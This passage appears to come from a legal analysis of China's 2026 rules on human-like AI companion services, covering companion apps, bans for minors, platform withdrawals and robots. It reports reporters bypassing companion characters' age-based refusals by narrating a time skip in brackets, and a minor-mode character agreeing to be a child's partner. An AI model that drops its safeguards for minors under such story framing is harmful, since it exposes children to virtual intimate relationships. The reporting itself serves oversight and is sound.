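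Under a capability test, by contrast, the assistant is covered, because it can reply like a person, remember a user's troubles and keep up an emotional exchange for weeks. It would be covered even if the woman had never opened it. The first paragraph of Article 2 supports this test, because it describes imitating a person's personality, thinking and manner of communication as something a system is able to do. Sang's two features are also capabilities, but if both were essential, the writing assistant would not be covered, because it has a memory but no assigned role.

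A test based only on what a service can do would cover too much. Any good assistant with a memory can comfort someone for weeks, so the exclusion for work assistants would exempt hardly any modern product. It is hard to believe the drafters intended that.

A use test depends on what happened between the woman and the machine. Her conversations are emotional, have gone on for two months, and build on each other, so they count as continuous emotional interaction. "Interaction" (互动) takes two parties, and "continuous" describes events over time more naturally than it describes a design. The exclusion also depends on whether a service "involves" (涉及) such interaction, which sounds like a question of fact. Zhang's tool that drifts into companionship fits this test. So does the writing assistant that Just Security warns can turn into a confidant, a case that, according to Just Security, the Measures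 do not clearly classify.

But Article 2 governs services, and the woman is one customer. Her colleague may use the same assistant only for invoices. Someone would have to decide what proportion of users like her brings the whole service within the Measures, which give no figure. The company would also have to read private conversations, or have software sort them, to learn whether the law applied to it. Regulators can't easily do this instead. Safety assessments must report how long people use a service, according to Just Security, but only providers that are already covered have to file them.

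Small changes to the story move the results in different directions:

| Version of the case | Design test | Capability test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She talks to the assistant about the divorce every night | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| The same, but the memory is switched off | Outside | Probably outside | Arguable |
| The memory is on, but she only drafts letters | Outside | Covered | Outside |
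| The company adds a nightly message asking how she is | Probably covered | Covered | Covered if she confides in reply |

The version without memory is arguable under a use test because the woman can supply the continuity herself, by pasting in last night's conversation or telling the story again. For her it is one long exchange, even though the system starts each night with no memory of the earlier ones.

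Parts of 董 and 汪's proposal also conflict in this example. The original case shows three of their four signs: connected exchanges, replies based on her history, and comfort that goes beyond the drafting. A service need not show all four, so the assistant looks like a human-like interactive service. But their general clause excludes it because its main function is still to write letters.

Of the three, a design test based on features probably fits the present wording best. It gives meaning to "provide" and a purpose to the exclusion for work assistants. Use would still count as evidence. If the company's own figures show thousands of customers returning at night to confide, and it keeps improving the features that bring them back, it can no longer claim that the companionship is accidental. On this reading, the Measures don't cover the assistant as first sold, but they probably do once it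 has the nightly message. A stricter official could rely on "involve" to cover it earlier.

Ma would make the boundary less important by grading services. The grade would depend on how strong a persona the provider sets, how much the service caters to emotion, how strongly its design encourages users to stay and how intense the continuing interaction is. Services with higher grades would have heavier duties on labels, time limits, minors and ways to leave. The writing assistant might then have to offer little more than an easy exit. Someone would still have to set the grade at which the duties begin.

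### California chose differently

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, applies to chatbots that are able to keep up human-like emotional interaction. As 董 and 汪 describe it, the definition stresses the ability to interact with people and the continuity of the relationship. The law exempts bots built around a practical function, the game characters mentioned earlier, and voice assistants that merely operate a consumer device and neither maintain a relationship nor prompt emotional responses. Xin reports that legislators added exemptions of this kind in September 2025, late in the bill's passage.

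The writing assistant would probably meet California's definition because of what it can do, and its maker would then rely on the exclusion for functional bots. China's exclusion covers a work assistant only once its maker has shown that the product involves no continuous emotional interaction, though California attaches a similar condition to voice assistants.

New York's law is closer to a checklist, in which 董 and 汪 identify three features: personalised memory, emotional interaction that the system starts itself, and sustained dialogue. The assistant as first sold has the memory and the dialogue but never raises the woman's feelings unprompted. With the nightly message, it would have all three. An official in China could apply that test without reading anyone's conversations.

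A broad definition also burdens companies less in California, because the duties are lighter. According to Just Security, companies must tell users they are talking to an AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have protocols on suicide and self-harm. For known minors, they must also give reminders every three hours to take a break and have safeguards against sexual material. The first version of the bill, according to Xin, would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or urging them to use the service more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too thin to justify government action, and the clause was dropped. The Chinese Measures kept the draft's provisions on dependence and its safety assessment, so a capability test would burden ordinary assistants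 much more in China.

Californians who have suffered actual harm can sue, which gives courts a chance to clarify the law's definitions in published cases. China relies mainly on administrative supervision, so the meaning of "continuous emotional interaction" will depend largely on which providers the provincial cyberspace offices require to file an assessment.

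## Which companion and virtual partner apps are covered?

Companion apps are the easiest services to classify. Latham & Watkins lists AI companions and virtual relationship services among the Measures' specific targets. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on the day the Measures took effect, says their aim is to curb dependence on such bots. It is harder to say which characters these apps may offer to which users, and whether a romance game with AI characters counts as a companion app.

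### How Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao work

Xingye (星野) comes from the Shanghai AI company MiniMax. Maoxiang (猫箱) belongs to ByteDance, which directed users of Doubao's custom characters to the app in July. Zhumengdao (筑梦岛) comes from a Shanghai company of the same name.

The three apps work in much the same way, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), which reports on tests from 15 July. A user chooses a character's looks, personality and background, then shapes its behaviour by talking to it. Characters come with a history and a plot in which the user plays a part. Ms Liu, a heavy user, told the newspaper that she most valued being the hero of the story and no longer a bystander.

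Xingye charges for pieces of the plot. After more than ten exchanges with a new character, the reporter saw a notice that a "file system" had been updated with new secrets, possibly about the user. Opening the file cost 400 diamonds (the app's currency), or 4 yuan. A new look for the character cost 99 diamonds, and a record of a declaration of love cost 200. Other items, such as the character's private notes or second account on a forum, cost 250 to 400 diamonds.

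Most of these features correspond to a test in Article 2:

| Feature | What it does | Test in Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Lets people in China join with a phone number | Offered to the public in mainland China |
| Character setting | Gives the AI a personality, a past and a way of talking | Imitates a natural person |
| Memory and plot | Let earlier conversations shape later ones | Continuous |
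| Romance, family roles and comfort | Respond to the user's feelings | Emotional interaction |
| Paid unlocks | Sell secrets, outfits and declarations of love | None |

The paid unlocks are evidence that the company designed the app to be romantic, although payment is not part of the definition. Because the company sells declarations of love, it can hardly argue that users introduced the romance themselves.

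At least one AI companion company seems to accept that the Measures apply to it. It told the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) that it planned no major changes to its business and would work on compliance (*AI情感陪伴新规施行在即*, 2026).

### Partners and relatives for adults only

In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, Article 14 bans virtual intimate relationships, such as those with virtual partners and relatives, for all users under 18.

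| User's age | Virtual partner or relative | Other human-like characters, such as a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | No | Yes, if a parent or other guardian consents |
| 14 to 17 | No | Yes, with protections for minors |
| 18 or over | Yes | Yes |

Adults may therefore use apps that offer a virtual husband or a virtual mother. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes a television report about a Japanese woman in her 40s who has a family and talks to an "AI husband" for up to 12 hours a day. A Chinese app could lawfully offer an adult a similar service if it issued the two-hour reminders and did not make the user's dependence a goal.

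The ban for minors is new in the final text. Article 12 of the CAC's draft allowed emotional companionship for any minor whose guardian expressly agreed, so a 13-year-old could have had a virtual boyfriend with her parents' permission. The final text prohibits this even with permission, but under this provision a 15-year-old no longer needs a guardian's consent to have an AI friend.

人民日报's commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026) defends the ban on the grounds that virtual partners take time from study and weaken young people's social skills, and that some of these apps also contain pornography or violence, or steal personal data. The objection about study and social skills applies even to a polite virtual boyfriend that never mentions sex, and Article 14 prohibits offering one to a 16-year-old. This fits Just Security's description of the target as emotional dependency itself, regardless of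 what a chatbot says. Since 1 March 2026, a separate measure on online information that may affect minors has required precautions against sexually suggestive material.

The meaning of "relative" is less clear. In Chinese, a girl may call an older boy 哥哥 ("older brother") simply because he is older, or because she likes him. Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten companion apps in their modes for minors and published the results in *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026) on 14 July, the day before the Measures took effect. Two of the apps, Yuni Neko (芋泥Neko) and Youguang (幽光), refused to play a parent but agreed at once to play a brother or sister. A sibling is a relative in the ordinary sense, so a provider that blocks only mothers and fathers risks breaking the ban. A best friend or a teacher probably falls outside it.

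### Simulated relatives for elderly users

Article 13 of the draft also forbade services that simulated an elderly user's relatives or "specific related persons" (特定关系人). *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*, from the Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone, accurately described this as a ban on simulating relatives or real-life personal relationships for elderly users.

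The final text has no such ban, so a company may offer a 75-year-old widow a character that speaks like her late husband. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) mentions people who have already recreated dead relatives with customised voices and personalities. Article 15 does require providers to guide elderly users towards healthy use, warn them prominently about safety risks and respond promptly when they ask for help.

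The draft encouraged AI companionship for the elderly but banned one of its most obvious forms, an AI son or granddaughter. That conflict may explain why the Measures omit this ban. The risk to old people remains. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults are both more prone to becoming attached to AI, even if they don't use it the most. The Measures protect children with a ban, but rely mainly on warnings and help to protect old people.

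### Do the apps know who is a minor?

Article 14 can work only if providers know their users' ages. Of the ten apps that Southern Metropolis Daily tested just before the Measures took effect, only two had a way to verify age. One, talkmaker, asked new users whether they were 18 and required a name and identity-card number from those who said yes. The other, Zhumengdao, required an identity check when the reporter wrote "I'm a 12-year-old pupil". Another app, Pengpeng (怦怦), let people start a romance without opening an account.

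Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026) reported on 16 July that some apps had become stricter about users' ages. EVE accepted only adults and checked their identity at login. MoMood asked users their age and required those who claimed to be 18 to give a name, an identity-card number and an emergency contact's phone number.

Xingye, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao still let new users start chatting without an immediate identity check. Maoxiang looked for clues to age in the conversation. One user who mentioned growing taller received a warning about minors, closed it and kept chatting. A reporter who claimed to be 13 got the same warning. Article 14 requires more than a warning. Once a provider has identified a user as a minor, it must switch the service to its mode for minors or take other measures under state rules. Maoxiang could argue that one sentence doesn't identify a user as a minor, since people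 in role-playing apps often write in character, but it would then need another effective way to identify minors.

The modes for minors remove much of what these apps normally offer. Xingye's minor mode requires a guardian's name, identity-card number and phone number. It has few characters, one of them a study companion set in a library, and closes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Maoxiang's home page still displayed an English teacher and a physics teacher, but neither opened.

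Zhumengdao limits minors to 40 minutes a day and sorts them into three age groups. Children aged 9 to 15 can use only a few characters, including a farming simulator, a Tang dynasty life simulator and a "Praise Simulator" (夸夸模拟器). Just before the Measures took effect, a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter tested the Praise Simulator in the mode for minors and asked it to be their partner. After some hesitation, it agreed and told the reporter to announce the relationship to everyone the next day. Unless the company has since corrected the character, it could still act as a virtual partner for children as young as nine.

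MoMood offers minors only two kinds of character, one for English practice and one for help with their emotions, and presents both as educational. If the characters that help with emotions have continuing exchanges with users, they provide emotional support under Article 2, even though MoMood calls them educational. A 12-year-old could then lawfully use them only with a guardian's consent.

Reporters also got past refusals by writing the romance into the story. When some characters said the user was too young, the reporters typed in brackets that time had passed and the two had fallen in love. Characters on Youguang, PinkTalk and other apps then carried on as lovers. None of the apps ended the story over the user's earlier claim to be a minor. A child who does this invents the relationship, but the app's character plays the partner, so the provider is probably still offering a virtual intimate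 relationship.

Minors could also get around the rules by opening a second account. Beijing News (新京报), in *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), described a pupil in her last year of junior secondary school who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. In August she had three adult accounts and one for minors. The adult accounts recommended mostly romance, while the account for minors recommended friendship. The company had separated virtual partners from virtual friends, much as Article 14 requires, but had not stopped her from registering as an adult.

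Stricter controls can cause trouble for children who have already paid. 程靓 (2026), writing for Beijing News in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, found a complaint from a self-described minor who had bought virtual currency to unlock a companion they had created. The app then restricted all its romantic characters, apparently without notice. Article 14 requires that restriction for minors, but Article 20 requires providers to tell users before withdrawing a service.

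### What reporters found in the characters themselves

A Beijing Daily reporter opened dozens of characters on 15 July. The notice that they were AI was in small grey-white letters, barely visible against the portrait, and no other reminder appeared once the conversation began. That looks like weak compliance with Article 18's disclosure duty.

Many characters under the "romance" tag were older brothers, guardians or family members, and their users often played someone weak, passive or neglected. Some of these characters had tens of thousands of users. Article 14 does not forbid them for adults, but providers may not offer them to minors as either partners or relatives. The reporter called the number listed on Xingye's website for reporting harmful content, and a recording said the line was out of service.

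Southern Metropolis Daily tested EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机) in late April and early May, before the Measures applied. Its reporters found modes for minors that users could skip with one tap, unclear AI labels, sexual innuendo and charges for intimate scenes. The newspaper's July report describes a later check of only one of the three, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, which reporters opened several times from 15 July. The app had added identity checks but still had many sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. Checking users' ages does not solve that problem, because Article 8 forbids pornographic content for adults as well.

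### Official action has mostly concerned content

Several well-known actions against companion apps came before the Measures took effect, so they must have rested on other rules.

| Date | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned Zhumengdao's operator | Older rules: the Measures did not yet exist, even as a draft |
| April 2026 | The CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI apps | Older rules: the Measures were not yet in force |
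| May 2026 | A district office in Hangzhou had EchoMe taken down | Not published: the Measures were not yet in force |
| By 21 July 2026 | Shanghai removed 14,000 characters in total | Not published: the total probably includes earlier removals |
| From 20 July 2026 | The CAC ran a campaign on the online environment for minors | Mainly content rules, though the Measures could also apply |

According to Sixth Tone, the 2025 summons was over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. Such content can break the law whether or not the service involves continuous emotional interaction. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that the CAC's April campaign also dealt with violent and vulgar material and content that violated minors' rights.

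EchoMe was removed after the newspaper's spring investigation. On 28 May the cyberspace office of Yuhang district told the newspaper's reporters that it had made the company withdraw the app and correct it. EchoMe had not returned by 21 July. MoMood's operator, by contrast, suspended the app itself on 21 May to work on compliance.

The figure of 14,000 characters comes from Tian Feng, the head of a research institute, quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily six days after the Measures took effect. Tian called it a cumulative total from a special campaign by the Shanghai office. It can't be used as a count of violations of the Measures. Tian did not say how many of the characters were companions and how many were work tools.

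The CAC announced its campaign for minors on 20 July and said it would deal with AI software whose badly designed characters produced suggestive or vulgar content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced a campaign on the online environment* (2026) classifies the campaign as content moderation and puts its length at four months. OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026) also lists harmful animations and algorithmic recommendations among the targets, so the campaign went well beyond companion apps.

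According to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary from 1 September, authorities removed or penalised 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals cover misinformation, violence, impersonation and content that endangers minors, with no separate figure for companion apps. As of early December, no published penalty is known to name a companion app and cite the Measures.

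In 法治日报, 陈姿含 describes Chinese AI regulation as moving from data and algorithms to content, and now to relationships between people and machines. Known action against companion apps has still mostly concerned content. Officials have removed sexualised characters, but they have not publicly punished a provider because a polite character made an adult dependent. The Shanghai office is likely to be among the first to consider such cases, since the companies behind Xingye and Zhumengdao are based there.

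### When is a romance game a companion app?

Romance games with AI characters are harder to classify because companion apps already resemble games. Youguang, for instance, displays "affection +1" during a conversation, as a dating game might. Zhang Shule, an entertainment-industry analyst, told Beijing Daily that AI companions would inevitably become something like games in which players level up, because this keeps users and gives companies more to sell. China licenses games and has a system to prevent addiction to them, but Zhang said neither yet covered AI characters.

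The Measures don't cover a detective game with a love interest if human writers wrote every line and the player picks replies from a list, because no AI takes part in the exchange. The player's attachment to the character doesn't change this.

In a second version, a language model generates the love interest's dialogue, but the character discusses only the case and the plot. The romance ends when the player solves the case after about ten hours. In a third version, the love interest also asks about the player's day, remembers the answer and sends a message the next evening.

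The third version is almost certainly a human-like interactive service because it has the essential features of Xingye. Calling it a game would not exempt it, because Article 2 does not list games among its exclusions and a romance has little in common with the tools it does list.

The studio could argue that the second version falls outside the measures because the character loves the detective, not the person holding the phone. But that argument would also exempt the clearest cases, Xingye and Maoxiang, whose users also play a part in a plot. The studio could better argue that the relationship ends with the story and takes in nothing from the player's life. Even so, ten hours of courtship with a character that remembers every scene could count as continuous. The answer probably depends on how much of the game is the romance. The studio has a good case if the player could remove the love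 interest and still have a detective game, but a poor one if the player is paying for the romance.

The second version would be easier to classify under 董 and 汪's redraft or California's law, which have exclusions for game characters. The Measures have no such exclusion. Unlike the draft, Article 4 of the final text lists the press and publication authorities, which license games in China, among the supervisors. The drafters may have expected some overlap with games, although these authorities also oversee books and other publications.

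Whether the game counts as a human-like interactive service matters most for a 16-year-old player. If it does, the studio cannot offer that player a virtual partner. If it does not, the romance only has to comply with the rules on games and on content for minors. A cautious studio could make the love interest a colleague for players under 18.

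## Are general assistants such as Doubao and Qwen covered?

The Measures probably do not cover ordinary chat with a general assistant, but they would have covered many of the custom characters these apps used to host. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all removed their characters by 15 July 2026 and kept the assistant. No official is known to have confirmed that the Measures do not cover the assistant itself. This may change as these products remember more about their users and start to act without being asked.

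### The assistant and the characters it hosted

Article 2 excludes services that answer knowledge questions or assist with work, but only if they involve no continuous emotional interaction. Asking Qwen why bread rises or having Doubao shorten a report involves none, even if someone makes a hundred such requests a month.

Custom characters fit the definition much more closely. According to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), Doubao's users could set a character's identity, tone, speaking style, field of knowledge and rules, and each character kept a separate memory of its conversations. Southern Metropolis Daily tried the function and found that users could also choose a voice or clone their own. Qwen offered many characters of its own as well as those that users had published. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists assistants, tutors, role-playing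 characters and companions among the things people could build in both apps.

Luo Mengmeng used Doubao to recreate her grandfather, who had died in 2023. She typed in his personality and habits and paid someone to copy his voice from messages she had saved (澎湃新闻, *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号*, 2026). From 2025 she talked to the character whenever she had time. It met the definition in Article 2 because it imitated a particular person, remembered their conversations and kept her company for months. It was also a virtual relative, which the Measures allow for adults.

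Another woman in the same article, Li Hui, described her character only as her father, who had died in a car accident in 2015 and called her by her childhood name. The character wrote first, used the name and asked whether she wanted to talk. Li had not described a personality, so the model supplied one. A platform would therefore struggle to argue that it had only provided a text box and that the user had created the emotional side of the service.

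| Test in Article 2 | Ordinary chat | Luo's "grandfather" | A character that checks spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the public in mainland China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitates a person's personality, thinking and manner | To some extent | Yes | To some extent |
| Continuous | Possibly, if it has a memory | Yes | Possibly, if it has a memory |
| Emotional | Not when it does tasks | Yes | No |
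| Result | Probably outside | Covered | Outside |

Luo was the only person who talked to her "grandfather" character, but that would not have exempted ByteDance from the measures, because the service was the function for making characters and talking to them, which any Doubao user could open.

### The withdrawals in June and July

Yuanbao closed its characters first. Tencent published a notice in mid-June and ended the function on 30 June. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that users had already noticed that popular characters, including Xiang Liu from the fantasy story 长相思, were missing.

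Doubao announced its withdrawal on the evening of 3 July, and Qwen notified users at about the same time. Qwen removed its characters in two steps. According to Stanciuc, it was to remove human-like characters and all user-made ones on 10 July, and the rest by 15 July. In *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), an essay republished on the business site Huxiu, the business commentator 王智远 writes that the first step applied only to Qwen's website. In both accounts, the function ends completely on 15 July.

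| App | Characters removed | Reason the company gave | Old conversations | Replacement offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 30 June | None reported | No longer displayed, then cleared | None reported |
| Qwen | 10 and 15 July | None reported | Inaccessible after the closure, then deleted | None |
| Doubao | 15 July | "Product function adjustments" | Users could view and save them until 15 October | Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app |

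None of the reported notices cites the Measures as the reason. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the two companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, but the wording of Doubao's notice doesn't support that. The evidence for a link to the Measures is the date and the views of outside experts. The link is still convincing, because two competitors are unlikely to have chosen 15 July by chance.

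When Luo wrote "Grandpa" just after midnight on 15 July, Doubao returned an error saying the character was now private and could not receive messages. The character's data still existed, because Doubao had given users three months to save it. Moving a character to another app was harder. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes a graduate student who had talked to one character for 673 days. She could not transfer her conversations because another user had made the character. She copied out its personality by hand and tried it in a different app, but its replies were no longer coherent.

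### The companies removed tools as well

All three apps also removed their characters for practical tasks. The Measures did not require this. They exclude characters that only correct grammar or plan train journeys, and they even allow adults to have virtual partners if the provider meets its duties.

Southern Metropolis Daily asked Alibaba and Tencent whether the task characters would return, but neither had replied when the paper published its report on 4 July. 第一财经's *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (2026) reported that some users complained the companies could have kept companions for adults by checking users' identities or charging for the service.

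ByteDance kept AI characters on Maoxiang, and people could still make human-like characters on Coze (扣子), its platform for building AI agents, according to 第一财经. Moving a character from Doubao to Maoxiang doesn't remove any legal duty, because the Measures apply to the service wherever it runs. It does separate the character from an app that people also use for homework and office work. An AI compliance researcher told Southern Metropolis Daily that ByteDance might be isolating the risk this way.

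### Why did they remove everything?

Xue Jun, a Peking University law professor, attributes the withdrawals mainly to compliance costs and legal risk. Companies may fear that they can't meet the requirements, or can't tell where a reasonable limit lies, Xue told 宋 and 温. They would then stop offering anything that officials might classify as a human-like interactive service. This would explain the date and breadth of the removals, but it is an outsider's inference, and Xue cites no figures for the cost of compliance.

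Zhang Linghan believes the platforms closed the function as a precaution because they were worried about "mixed use" (混用), where a character built as a tool turns into a companion, and had too many characters to check each one.

Mixed use is hard to detect because a reviewer can tell little from a character's settings about its later conversations. Suppose a user publishes a "travel planner" with a cheerful manner and a good memory, and a reviewer reads the settings and approves it. One customer books a trip to Yunnan, while another spends the winter telling the planner about the wife he used to travel with. To find the second case, the company would have to keep monitoring private conversations after approval. An unnamed source told 第一财经 that user-made characters were too numerous and varied for the platforms to review them all.

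The companies haven't published how many of their characters drifted in this way. The removal of 14,000 characters in Shanghai suggests that user-made characters are difficult to review, but that campaign mostly concerned content. Qwen removed its human-like and user-made characters first and the others five days later, so it had some way of telling them apart. The difficulty of checking characters, which is Zhang's explanation, explains why Qwen dropped everything its users had made, but not why it then dropped the rest.

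*别想用软色情做智能体的跳板* (陈玉立, 2026), another Huxiu commentary, adds that the platforms also distributed these characters. A character that one person makes and uses alone can do only limited harm. Once a platform puts it in a public gallery, a ranking or a recommendation feed, the platform helps spread it and can no longer easily blame the user who wrote it.

An anonymous person who works in AI content safety, speaking about several companies at once, gave Southern Metropolis Daily a simpler reason: the companies had not finished their safety assessments in time. This is plausible because they had only about three months to prepare, and Yicai (第一财经) noted in early July that the standards for grading services were still unpublished. But a late assessment should cause only a temporary closure. Almost five months later, there is no known report of either app bringing its characters back, so unfinished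 assessments are unlikely to be the whole reason.

王智远 accepts that compliance was costly but considers weak revenue the deeper cause. By his figures, the American companion service Character.AI earned about $30 million in 2025 from 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 per user. MiniMax, the company behind Xingye, earned $5 per paying user from its companion apps and $56 from its video tool Hailuo. Each message also uses computing power, so the users who send the most messages are the most expensive to serve.

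These figures come from stand-alone companion apps and may not apply to a function inside Doubao. 王 claims, without giving a source, that Doubao's activity and retention hardly changed when the app temporarily removed every character except its main one. Weak revenue also doesn't explain why ByteDance kept Maoxiang, which he says earned only about $2.27 million from iPhone users in a year. 王 argues that Maoxiang is cheaper to supervise because the company designs the characters itself. But according to Doubao's own notice, users could create new characters in Maoxiang.

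王 also makes a legal mistake that affects his argument about cost. He writes that a large platform would have had to complete the full safety assessment even if it kept only one entrance for task characters. Article 22 applies to providers of human-like interactive services, so a large platform that offered only tools would not need the assessment. The difficulty would be proving that it offered only tools, which again raises the issue of mixed use.

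Official pressure may have played a part. *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线* (杨, 2026) reports that authorities had briefed the large AI platforms on the rules beforehand and told them to check users' ages and prevent emotional manipulation and overspending. It does not name the authorities or mention an order to remove the characters.

Doubao said it dropped the characters because of a change to the product, which may also be partly true, since it was already moving towards tasks by then. *豆包任务模式深夜上线！国产 AI Agent 要卷到普通用户了？* (雷科技, 2026) reported that Doubao gave most users a free "task mode" in June. Later that month, Doubao began charging for features aimed mainly at office work.

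The best-supported explanation is legal risk combined with mixed use, which accounts for the date, the removal of user-made tools and the move to Maoxiang. Low revenue probably made the decision easier, and may explain why Qwen did not keep even its own task characters. Smaller apps that depend on companionship stayed open under the same law, as Just Security observed.

### Can ordinary chat become companionship?

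People still confide in AI now that the characters have been removed. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, began talking to an AI in early 2026 because a well-known chain had opened next door and she sometimes had fewer than five tables of customers a day. She spent hours asking it how to improve the business, and gradually began to talk about how hard and sad the work was. 冷杉RECORD reports that she noticed the custom characters only later and chose one as a partner.

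Cheng's case is a good argument that the Measures should cover the assistant. She started confiding before she had a character with a role, and the withdrawal in July would not have affected that earlier kind of conversation. Doubao also has a name, a familiar cartoon figure and a voice, and 王 calls it the app's "main character".

A user could also rebuild a character without the function. She could tell the ordinary assistant to act as her grandfather, describe how he spoke and ask it to remember. If the assistant agrees and resumes the role the next day, she has most of what Luo had. The company would no longer be offering a tool for making characters, but its service would still "involve" continuous emotional interaction in the ordinary sense of the word.

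However, Article 2 excludes two of the main things that a general assistant does. The exclusion and the word "continuous" were both added after the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, which also suggests that general assistants are not covered. The drafters would have had no reason to narrow the text if they had wanted the Measures to cover every assistant capable of a sympathetic conversation.

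Experts who have commented on the withdrawals also treat the assistant as separate. Zhang places search and writing tools outside the Measures. Huang Wenhong told Cui that the rules set safety limits on human-like services without stopping even custom characters. The three companies evidently agree that the assistant is separate, since they removed the characters and left the assistant running. No regulator is known to have objected, although officials may have started with more urgent cases.

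陈姿含 focuses on a service's design and purpose. By that standard, an assistant built to answer questions is outside the measures, but one tuned to become the user's closest friend would not be, even if its maker still called it an assistant.

Memory, a warm voice and users who confide in it are not enough individually to bring an assistant within the definition. The combination makes a stronger case, but under the design test, which fits the wording best, the result depends on how the company uses it. Doubao is still a study tool if it remembers that a user failed an exam and uses that to suggest a revision plan. But if it brings up the exam every evening, says it has been worrying about her and asks her to stay longer, the company is providing companionship.

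So the ordinary chat in Doubao and Qwen is probably outside the Measures as long as emotional support remains incidental to it.

### The kind of AI agent the state promotes

Two months before the withdrawals, the government published a policy supporting 智能体 in the word's other sense, which is software that carries out tasks. Its examples are phone assistants, AI stewards built into devices and agents that run in the cloud, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

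The CAC issued the policy on 8 May with the planning commission and the industry ministry, both of which also signed the Measures. The policy is meant to advance a State Council target, set in August 2025, for use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027. The official who explained the policy listed leaks of private data, actions beyond what the user authorised, and loss of control over the agent's behaviour as risks of such agents, but did not list emotional dependence.

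The May policy supports a narrow reading of the Measures, because a government that wants most people to use task-performing agents within a year or so is unlikely to want all of those agents to carry the same legal duties as virtual partners. But the policy doesn't settle the matter, since it neither changes Article 2 nor grants an exemption. The State Council document that set the 70% target also called for more companion apps, so the government doesn't oppose companionship services as such.

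### Doubao since August

As of early December, no known official statement addresses whether the measures cover ordinary chat in Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao. In mid-August some users claimed online that the characters had been removed only temporarily. 冷杉RECORD could not confirm this, and the platforms had not publicly responded to nearly a thousand complaints. In mid-September 澎湃新闻 still described the characters as offline. Doubao's deadline for saving old data passed on 15 October, so users who had saved nothing would have to start again even if the function returned.

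ByteDance has meanwhile made its assistant more active. On 24 November it opened Xiaodou (小豆), a personal agent that looks like Doubao, to invited users. 爱范儿's *实测小豆* (2026) reports that Xiaodou's functions are due to reach the main Doubao app over time.

When the reviewer logged in with a Doubao account, Xiaodou already had a summary of the reviewer's work and habits, including a recent test of simulated cloth. With permission, it can also read the user's contacts, calendar, text messages and location. It makes suggestions before the user asks, watches prices and makes phone calls. In one 54-second call to a restaurant, it said that it was an AI and was recording, then found out that the reviewer did not need a booking.

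The reviewer also set up a long-term health plan: asleep by 11.30 p.m., up at about 7.30 a.m., exercise three times a week and a report every Monday at nine. Xiaodou suggested a short spoken update each day. This service is plainly continuous and involves a kind of care, but Article 2 refers to *emotional* care, and recording someone's bedtimes is closer to what a fitness app does.

Continuity is therefore easy to prove for Xiaodou, and whether the measures cover it depends on whether its interaction counts as "emotional". A small change could be enough to make it so. For example, if the daily update began by asking why the user had slept badly, and Xiaodou then discussed the answer, a health reminder would become a nightly conversation about the user's troubles. Adding such a function would require a safety assessment, so ByteDance will have to decide whether the interaction is emotional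 before it brings Xiaodou's functions into the main Doubao app.

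## Are robots, smart speakers, counselling tools and study tools covered?

Article 2 of the Measures does not mention devices or professions, so the same tests apply to a robot as to a phone app, with the following results.

| Product | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot for companionship | Covered | It talks like a person and keeps its owner company for months; a robot that works entirely offline is less certain |
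| Talking toy with a personality and a memory | Covered | Its way of communicating matters, not its shape |
| Robot pet that only purrs and moves | Probably not covered | It imitates an animal |
| Smart speaker that answers questions | Not covered | The exchange is continuous but not emotional |
| Conversation companion for old people | Covered | Article 6 encourages such services but does not exempt them |
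| Counselling chatbot with repeated sessions | Covered | It gives emotional support; health rules apply as well |
| Mood questionnaire or breathing guide | Not covered | It has no human-like exchange with the user |
| Study tutor | Depends on what it does besides teaching | Continuous emotional interaction ends the exclusion |
| Customer service | Depends on whether it befriends the customer | As above, though ordinary service bots are outside |
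| Digital human in a scripted video or sales stream | Not covered | It has no lasting emotional exchange with any viewer |
| Digital human that acts as a companion | Covered | Separate draft rules would apply as well |

### Companion robots

UBTech (优必选), a Chinese robot maker, launched its U1 series of life-size, realistic humanoids in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026, at prices from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. The newspaper 法治日报 reports that a life-size bionic robot launched in late June had more than 13,000 orders before the launch event ended. It does not name the brand, but the date and description fit the U1. At the U1's lowest price, those orders would total almost 1.6 billion yuan.

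A UBTech representative told Southern Metropolis Daily on 6 July that the robot was an emotional companion for adults and that the company treated the Measures as its minimum standard. The representative said the robot would offer company but not an intimate relationship, and was "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". UBTech expected to deliver the first robots in mid-September.

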